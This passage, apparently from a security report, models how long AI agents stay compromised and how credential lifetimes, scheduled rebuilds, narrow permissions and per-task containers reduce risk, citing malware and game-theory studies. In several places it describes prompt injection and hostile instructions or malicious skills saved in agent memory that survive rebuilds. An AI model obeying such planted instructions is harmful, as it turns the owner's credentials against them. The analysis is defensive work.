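An attacker with a foothold in the agent's system can keep access after a credential expires, because the agent's software keeps fetching new credentials and the attacker can copy each one. An attacker who steals a refresh token can also get new credentials, even without a foothold. If an agent's access tokens last an hour but its refresh token lasts 90 days, someone who steals both can keep access for up to 90 days.

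Intruders often stay much longer than a short-lived access token lasts. In the break-ins that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median stay was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, Kutscher reports. That is long enough for 336 consecutive one-hour tokens to expire. For espionage, the median was 122 days, and some malware on network devices survived reboots and stayed for nearly 400. Organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, while those that learned from someone else took 25, according to Help Net Security. These are mostly organisations that could afford an investigation, so an intruder on a home computer that runs an agent could probably stay longer.

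Replacing the credentials first doesn't remove such an attacker, who can read the new ones. The owner has to close the way in, rebuild the machine from clean files, revoke every credential it held, and only then issue new ones. The owner has to revoke each credential at the service that issued it, not just on the agent's machine. Attackers can change credentials too. In cases that Help Net Security describes, they took dozens of powerful credentials from a company's credential store in one session, then changed the passwords of privileged accounts to lock the defenders out.

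### Rebuilding on a schedule

An owner who can't tell whether an intruder is present can rebuild the machine regularly anyway. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, tested this idea on a file service that ran as four copies on separate computers. The service gives correct results as long as no more than one copy is faulty at a time. Each copy goes through the same routine, at staggered times and whether or not anyone suspects an attack:

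1. A timer that an attacker can't change without touching the machine interrupts its work.
2. The machine saves its data and restarts with clean code from a disk that software can't alter.
3. It discards its old communication keys and agrees on new ones. Its permanent private key stays in a separate chip, which signs messages without ever revealing the key.
4. It compares its saved data with the other copies and replaces anything that is out of date or corrupt.

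With about 200 megabytes of data, recovery took up to 43 seconds, and an attacker would have had as little as 4 minutes to corrupt two copies. With a gigabyte, the figures were 144 seconds and 10.5 minutes. Castro and Liskov simulated the restarts and the special hardware, and their computers are now very old, so the times show only that frequent rebuilding was already practical then.

The first three steps suit an agent well. Its owner can keep the program in a container image, replace the running container every night, and give the new one fresh credentials. Storing the key in a separate chip would also stop a thief from copying it, although an attacker who had broken into the system could still use the chip to sign things.

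The fourth step is the problem, because an agent's saved memory changes all the time and a lone agent has no other copies to compare it with. Running several agents side by side wouldn't easily solve this, since the method needs copies that always behave identically, and two agents that read the same email would write different notes. If a rebuild restores the old memory unchanged, it also restores any hostile instruction in it.

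Restoring an older backup may not help either. Intruders stay for a median of 14 days before discovery, so a backup made a week before discovery would be suspect in more than half of cases. An owner could keep dated copies of the agent's memory for several months, review what changed before restoring one, and run sensitive tasks such as payments without saved memory. Project folders need the same care. SiliconANGLE reports that one credential-stealing program puts files in hidden folders such as .claude, where AI coding tools read them.

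In the standard example, attackers compromise the agent 0.75 times a year on average. If each foothold lasted until the next rebuild and the attacker didn't return, rebuilding every 30 days would leave the agent under an attacker's control for about 11 days a year. Daily rebuilding would reduce that to about 9 hours. Rebuilding more often wouldn't change the chance of being compromised, and the attacker could get back in if the rebuild used an image that still contained the flaw.

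### Making attacks unprofitable

How often to reset access depends partly on how hard it is for an attacker to regain it. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this question as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of something, such as a password or a computer. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but neither knows who has control until they move. Each move lowers a player's score by a fixed amount, so each player tries to stay in control for as much of the time as possible without moving too often.

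Let k be the time an attacker must hold control to earn back the cost of a takeover. If a takeover costs $20 and control is worth $2 a day, k is 10 days. Suppose the defender resets at regular intervals, starting at a random time that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker arrives halfway through an interval on average, so a takeover brings control for an average of at most half the interval. If the interval is shorter than 2k, or 20 days here, the attacker loses money on average, so Van Dijk and colleagues conclude that the attacker does best to give up.

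Credential thieves usually do know when a reset happens, because the old credential stops working. An attacker who moves immediately after each reset keeps control for almost the whole interval, so the interval has to be shorter than k, or 10 days in this example. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues apply this stricter rule to a company with 10,000 keys in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*. They assume that an attack costs $10,000 and captures all the keys. Each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year and costs the company $200 a year, while replacing a key costs $1. The attacker would need three months to recover the $10,000, so the company should replace its keys at least that often.

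The answer changes quickly if attacks become cheaper:

| Cost of an attack | Longest interval that deters the attacker | Cost of replacing each key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3 months | $4 a year |
| $1,000 | 9 days | $40 a year |
| $100 | 22 hours | $400 a year |

In the last row, replacing the keys costs more than the theft would. If AI makes attacks cheap, frequent resets are worthwhile only when they cost almost nothing, so in practice software has to do them automatically. A company that can detect thefts can reset its keys less often. If it had a one-in-10,000 chance of noticing the theft of each key, and noticing made all the stolen keys worthless, Bowers and colleagues calculate that it could wait 248 days between resets instead of three months.

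A reset also has to remove the attacker. In one variant that van Dijk and colleagues describe, only reinstalling a machine's software takes back control from an attacker who used a zero-day.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether to reset credentials at regular intervals. Bowers and colleagues recommend random intervals for passwords, since an attacker who knows the date of the next reset can plan around it. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) proves that regular intervals are best if the attacker's delays follow the same random pattern every time. For an agent with hourly tokens, this choice probably matters much less than keeping the interval short.

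A bigger difficulty is that owners rarely know k. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) criticises the game for relying on detailed knowledge of the attacker. A spy may value one mailbox so highly that no practical interval is short enough. The game also treats the value of control as growing steadily with time, but an attacker who copies ten years of email in the first five minutes has already taken most of the account's value.

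### Lifetimes for different kinds of access

None of this evidence establishes an exact best lifetime. The ranges below are judgements based on how fast thieves act, how long intruders stay and how burdensome renewal is.

| Type of access | Suggested lifetime | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access token for routine work | 15 to 60 minutes, with automatic renewal | Useless to most thieves who need a day |
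| Permission to pay, delete or change access rights | One action, within a few minutes | The agent seldom needs it, and misuse is costly |
| Browser session | One task, and at most a working day | A copied cookie may bypass the password |
| Refresh token | 7 to 30 days, ending early at any rebuild after a suspected break-in | A thief can keep turning it into new access tokens |
| API key, where the service offers no tokens | 30 to 90 days, with automatic replacement | Leaked keys otherwise work for years |
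| The agent's machine or container | 1 to 7 days between clean rebuilds | Shorter than the median stay of 14 days |

Access periods shorter than these ranges interrupt more tasks. A 20-minute task that starts at a random point in the life of a one-hour token has a one-in-three chance of being cut off when the token expires. The agent can avoid this by requesting a new token at the start. Tasks that last longer than the token need a renewal partway through, and they have to resume safely if the renewal fails so that the agent doesn't, for example, send the same invoices twice.

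If a person had to approve every renewal, access that expired hourly would mean 24 requests a day, some in the middle of the night, and most owners would start clicking "Allow" without reading. They could then approve an attacker's request too. It makes more sense to renew routine access automatically and ask the owner to approve only unusual or expensive actions.

Short lifetimes also make the agent depend on the service that issues its tokens. One-hour tokens require about 8,800 renewals a year, and five-minute tokens about 105,000. If one renewal in 10,000 failed, there would be about one failure a year with one-hour tokens and ten or eleven with five-minute tokens. An agent that renews a one-hour token at the halfway point can keep working through a 30-minute outage, but a two-hour outage will stop it. The issuing service is also an attractive target, because whoever controls it can create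 credentials for every agent that relies on it.

### When seconds are enough

Kutscher reports that the median time Mandiant measured for one criminal group to hand a compromised system to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the investigations, according to Help Net Security. In one of those hand-offs, about 70 minutes passed before the second group did anything by hand, so the 22-second median doesn't measure how soon the damage starts. But owners can no longer count on having several hours between a minor infection and a serious one.

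If a thief needs one minute, cutting a token's lifetime from an hour to five minutes lowers the thief's chance of success only from 98% to 80%, and it requires twelve times as many renewals. Even with a one-minute token, the thief would succeed 37% of the time. Limiting what the token allows is more useful here. A thief can't steal email with a token that can only read one calendar, however quickly they act. In April 2026, an attacker used an exposed GitHub token to run expensive processors at the victim's expense, SiliconANGLE reports. A token without permission to start those machines would have prevented this even if it had never expired.

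Narrow permissions also help against prompt injection, where the attacker gets the agent to misuse its own credentials instead of stealing them. Some services can restrict a token to certain network addresses, which stops a thief from using a copy elsewhere but wouldn't stop an attacker who is already inside the network. In the six-hour theft that Google described, the traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate.

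Suppose an agent works with ten accounts and needs each for one hour a day, at unrelated times. With standing access, an attacker who breaks in can reach all ten at once. If the agent holds a credential only while it is using the account, the attacker finds about 0.4 accounts open on average. An attacker who can stay for a full day will still see all ten credentials, so the owner needs to rebuild the system often as well as keep access narrow.

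## Batch jobs, interactive programs and persistent agents compared

The model gives very different risks for the same agent run as a nightly batch job, an interactive program or a persistent agent. Suppose the batch job runs for an hour each night from a newly built image and gets every fix within a day (D = 1). The interactive program runs for eight hours a day, and its user installs each fix within 10 days. The persistent agent runs continuously, with the standard patch delay of 43 days. If the other inputs of the standard example stay the same, the one-year risk is about 0.2% for the batch job, 5.5% for the interactive program and 53% for the persistent agent.

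The delays and running times are assumptions. The delays roughly match the medians Qualys reported, under 14 days for laptops and 63 days for a flaw in Jenkins. Eight hours of use a day may be too high an estimate. *Online Binary Models are Promising for Distinguishing Temporally Consistent Computer Usage Profiles* (2021) recorded how 31 people used their computers over eight weeks and found an average of 4.9 hours a day, ranging from 0.6 to 15.3. At 4.9 hours a day, the interactive program's risk would be 3.4%.

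### Running time or patching?

The three cases differ in both running time and patch delay. Combining every running time with every delay separates the two effects:

| Running time | Patched within 1 day | Patched within 10 days | Patched within 43 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour a day | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% |
| 8 hours a day | 1.6% | 5.5% | 23% |
| 24 hours a day | 4.6% | 15% | 53% |

The persistent agent has 0.75 expected compromises a year, about 375 times as many as the nightly job's 0.002. Running for one hour a day instead of 24 accounts for a factor of about 24, and faster patching for a factor of about 16. Either change alone would remove most of the risk. A nightly job that still uses a 43-day-old image has a risk of 3.4%, and a persistent agent that gets every fix within a day has a risk of 4.6%.

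The table leaves out attacks that can wait for the next run, such as hostile emails. If every attack could wait, the risks in the three original cases would be about 5%, 15% and 53%, so running nightly reduces risk much less for an agent that mostly reads email than for one with an open port.

Running less also gives little protection under constant attack. At one working attack a day, the nightly job on the old image has a 96% risk and the persistent agent 98%, because attacks that frequent push both close to 100%. Fast patching still helps at that rate, lowering the persistent agent's risk to 70% and the nightly job's to 29%. The old-image job is slightly safer than the promptly patched persistent agent when attacks are rare, but much less safe when they are common.

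### Fifty laptops in Montreal

There is little direct evidence on whether running time affects the risk of compromise. The closest test is *A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013), which followed 50 people in Montreal for four months. Everyone used the same model of Windows laptop with the same antivirus program. Scripts recorded how long each laptop was on and how long it was online, and participants brought their laptops in for inspection every month.

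The antivirus program detected malware on 19 laptops (38%). The inspections found threats that it had missed on 10 (20%), mostly adware and other unwanted software. The 2013 paper linked the risk to the number of applications people installed and the websites they visited, but it did not analyse running time.

A later paper, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018), compared participants who had encountered malware with those who had not. The last column below gives the paper's hourly results converted to the change in odds for every extra 100 hours, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

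| Measure | Average, malware encountered | Average, no malware | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours switched on | 1,793 | 1,522 | 1.05 (0.97 to 1.13) |
| Hours online | 328 | 169 | 1.45 (1.04 to 2.00) |

The paper's text gives 1.048 for 100 hours online, but that appears to be the result for hours switched on.

The link between hours switched on and malware encounters was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect. The least-used laptop was on for 109 hours and the most-used for 2,882, or about 24 hours a day. If the estimated relationship held across that range, the most-used laptop would have had 3.7 times the least-used laptop's odds of encountering malware. The data are compatible with anything from about half the odds to 29 times the odds, which includes both no effect and the 24-fold effect in the model.

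Time online is closer to the model's running share, which counts only the time when attackers can reach the software. The laptops were online for an average of 242 hours out of 1,629. But people who spend longer online also do more. Participants who encountered malware visited more than twice as many web pages as the others, and 12 of the 14 participants who used peer-to-peer file sharing encountered malware. The result for time online was also one of ten comparisons of behaviour, which makes a chance finding more likely.

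Patching showed no clear effect either, as both groups had an average of seven outdated applications. The study is a weak test of the model because the antivirus program caught most of the counted malware before it could do harm, and at least 17 of the 95 detected threats had arrived on portable storage devices. It also didn't study zero-days or targeted attacks.

*Comparing Victims of Phishing and Malware Attacks* (2015) also links malware attacks to more frequent internet use and more browsing. For phishing, only targeted browsing seemed to raise the risk. Both studies suggest that what people do online matters at least as much as how long they are connected. The same may be true of an agent that reads hostile content.

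### Attacks on devices that are always on

Home cameras, routers and storage devices run day and night with little supervision, much like persistent agents. The Mirai malware family spreads between such devices, often by trying default passwords. It normally stays in working memory, so a restart removes it, but the device can then be infected again.

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, infected seven vulnerable devices with Mirai, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Attackers reinfected six of them, after an average of 2 to 47 minutes depending on the device. The seventh, a camera, went 48 hours without being reinfected. The researchers traced this to a 30-minute block on logins after each failed attempt.

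Even the slowest of the six reinfections implies about 30 working attacks a day. At that rate, a device online for only an hour would have a 72% chance of infection, so a short running time gives little protection against attacks this frequent.

Yet infections rarely returned in customers' homes. Çetin and colleagues also tracked 97 customers of a European internet provider who had dealt with a Mirai infection, and only five had another within five months. Some may have left the device disconnected or reset a router in a way that closed the open port. The researchers considered several explanations but found none satisfactory, so the laboratory rate may not apply to most homes.

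The same study offers some evidence that infections last longer on devices that stay on. Among customers who received no warning, the median infection lasted 66 hours on the provider's main consumer network and 198 hours on its business network. Çetin and colleagues suggest that businesses restart their devices less often. But the business network also had more routers, security cameras and videoconferencing equipment, so device type may explain part of the difference.

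Here too, a higher infection rate among always-on devices could come from old software as much as from continuous running. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* reports that more than 500,000 machines on the internet still run Boa, a web server whose developers abandoned it in 2005. Owners of home devices generally can't replace such a component themselves, and the manufacturer may no longer publish updates.

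### How long an attacker benefits

The one-year risks count break-ins but not how long they last. Suppose malicious code disappears when a program closes, and that attacks succeed halfway through a run on average. The code then stays for half an hour in the nightly job and four hours in the interactive program. If it stays in the persistent agent for 14 days, the median in Mandiant's investigations, the expected time under an attacker's control is:

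- about 4 seconds a year for the nightly job
- about 14 minutes a year for the interactive program
- about 10.5 days a year for the persistent agent.

These averages overstate the difference in damage, because a thief can copy a password within seconds. They matter more for attacks that do more damage the longer they last, such as reading new mail or changing a company's records a little every day.

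Evidence from home devices suggests that a restart helps only if it removes the malware. Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, followed infections among 760 customers of a Dutch internet provider:

| Malware | Customers | Mean duration | Median duration | Still infected after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QSnatch, which survives a restart | 228 | 108 days | 76 days | about 30% |
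| Windows malware, which survives a restart | 425 | 36 days | 0 days | about 10% |
| Mirai, which a restart removes | 107 | 19 days | 1 day | none |

QSnatch infects only QNAP storage devices, and QNAP's removal instructions list 84 actions. The malware also blocks updates by changing the address the device downloads them from. The infections may therefore have lasted so long partly because QSnatch is hard to remove, or because of who owns these devices. Windows malware also survives a restart but usually disappeared much sooner, perhaps because antivirus programs can remove it without the owner's help.

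An interactive program has an advantage over a nightly job or a persistent agent because someone at the keyboard may notice trouble and stop it. In the Montreal study, however, half of the people whose laptops had undetected infections noticed nothing strange. Nine of the 18 undetected threats were adware, which often changes what appears on the screen. A thief copying an agent's tokens would be harder to notice.

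Warnings don't always help either. In an experiment by Çetin and colleagues, 77% of customers who received an email about their infection were free of it within 14 days, compared with 74% of those who received no warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the provider cut off most of a customer's internet access until they responded, the share rose to 92%. Pausing an agent after a suspicious action may therefore work better than warning its owner.

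### When continuous running helps

A persistent agent is easier to watch than a job that runs for an hour. It can send its logs to a monitoring service all day, and its maintainers can install an urgent fix at any time. According to the *2025 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* from Sysdig, a security company, its customers receive alerts within five seconds on average, and those using its more advanced tools complete an investigation in under three and a half minutes. Sysdig sells these tools, and its customers are probably better prepared than most people who run an agent at home.

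A short job may finish before anyone can respond to an alert. If the system then deletes the container, it may also delete the evidence of what happened. The owner can avoid this by sending logs to another machine while the job runs.

People can also forget about a job that rarely causes trouble. *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (2020) examined images for work that resembles batch jobs. It points out that an operating system version stops receiving security updates at the end of its life. Rebuilding an image on such a version every night would give it a new date but no new security fixes for the operating system. The paper also notes that attacking a system through a container is difficult because the container is relatively isolated, so an old image doesn't necessarily lead to a break-in.

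In the standard example, a nightly job that received every fix a year late would have a one-year risk of 25%. That is less than half the risk of the neglected persistent agent, but more than five times the risk of a persistent agent patched within a day.

A short job can still use long-lived credentials. Sysdig found that 60% of organisations had at least one service account (an account that programs use to log in) with administrator access and keys that nobody replaced regularly. Creating a new credential for each run would help only if it expired soon after the run.

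### Containers that live for minutes

Many programs already run only briefly. Sysdig found that 60% of its customers' containers lasted a minute or less and 74% lasted five minutes or less, mostly because they had finished their work. Sysdig did not compare how often attackers compromised short-lived and long-lived containers, and no published study seems to have done so.

A service can have a high running share even if its containers are short-lived. If it replaces its container every minute, for example, attackers can reach it all day. Frequent replacement limits how long malicious code survives, but an attacker can repeat the break-in until someone updates the image.

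Bangalore and Sood (2009) tested a similar idea on web servers in *Securing web servers using self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT)*. Their system regularly replaced each server with a clean copy, whether or not anyone suspected an attack, so that each copy was exposed for less than a minute. This slowed the server's responses only slightly. The tests show that rapid replacement was practical under heavy use, but they didn't measure how many attacks it would stop.

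Cloud companies also offer "serverless functions", small programs that run only when called. These don't always start clean, because creating a container takes time and providers often keep one "warm" to reuse for the next call. According to *Serverless Computing* (2021), a warm container restores most of its files after each run but keeps a small temporary folder, which an attacker could use to keep an attack going across several runs. *Cold Start Latency in Serverless Computing* (2023) warns that methods for avoiding slow starts can extend the life of vulnerable containers and expose data left over from earlier runs.

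How long a warm container survives depends on the provider and on how often something calls it. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) reports that most providers remove an idle function after 8 to 20 minutes. *Has Your FaaS Application Been Decommissioned Yet?* (2022) tested how long regular calls could keep the same copy running:

| Provider | Time between calls | Longest life of one copy |
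|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 minutes | 145 minutes |
| IBM | 10 minutes | 336 minutes |
| Microsoft | 6 to 12 minutes | 20 minutes |

With those settings, an agent that woke every 30 minutes, like OpenClaw's default background check, would usually start in a new container. An agent that woke every five minutes might use the same one for more than two hours. An attacker who could trigger the agent, for instance by sending it messages, might be able to keep a compromised container running in the same way. Two hours is still far less than Mandiant's median of 14 days.

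### An agent rebuilt for each task

An agent can seem continuous to its owner even if the software starts a clean container for every task, because the agent keeps its memory outside the container and loads it when the next task starts. OpenClaw can already work partly like this. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an option to run commands in restricted containers, which can be set up without network access or permission to change their main files. The agent's memory stays outside the containers in text files and a database.

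The weakness of this design is whatever passes from one task to the next. *pokiSEC* (2025), which describes a disposable container for studying malware, gives the chance that malware survives the container's deletion as the chance that something escapes from the container multiplied by the chance that a later run loads it again.

*ZoneClaw* (2026) notes that OpenClaw-style agents reload their memory files in every session, so the chance that an agent with permanent memory loads a harmful entry after a rebuild may be close to 1. If 20% of successful attacks save something harmful to memory and the agent always loads it, 20% survive the rebuild. Rebuilding ten times as often wouldn't change that share. If a review of new entries stopped three-quarters of the harmful ones from loading, only 5% of successful attacks would survive.

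Memory can also contain programs. *Your Agent, Their Asset* describes lasting files that include "skills", pieces of code that the agent can run and its owner can install from outside sources. If a malicious skill is among the files that carry over, a rebuild puts the attacker's code back into the clean container.

Rebuilding for each task still has some advantages if memory and credentials carry over:

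| Advantage of a fresh start | If memory carries over | If credentials carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the latest fixes | Yes, if someone has updated the image | Yes, if someone has updated the image |
| Removes malicious code from the running program | Yes, unless a saved skill restarts it | Yes, but a thief may be able to log in again |
| Removes planted instructions | No | Yes, if the memory is new |
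| Makes stolen credentials useless | Yes, if they expire and memory holds no copies | No |
| Prevents one task from affecting another | No | Only partly, since every task can reach the same accounts |

The owner can keep more of these advantages by carrying over less information between tasks. A task that sorts invoices may need a list of suppliers but not the agent's notes from a month of browsing. The container could get read-only access to that list and a credential that works only for the invoice folder and expires when the task ends. The agent would then learn less from each task, so the owner would have to decide which tasks need long-term memory.

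A program also has to wait for messages and start the containers. In OpenClaw, the Gateway does this, and it runs continuously. Suppose half of the exploited flaws in the standard example are in the Gateway and the rest are in containers that run for a total of one hour a day with current fixes. If the Gateway still has a patch delay of 43 days, the one-year risk is 31%, nearly all of it from the Gateway. Patching the Gateway within a day would reduce the risk to 2.4%.
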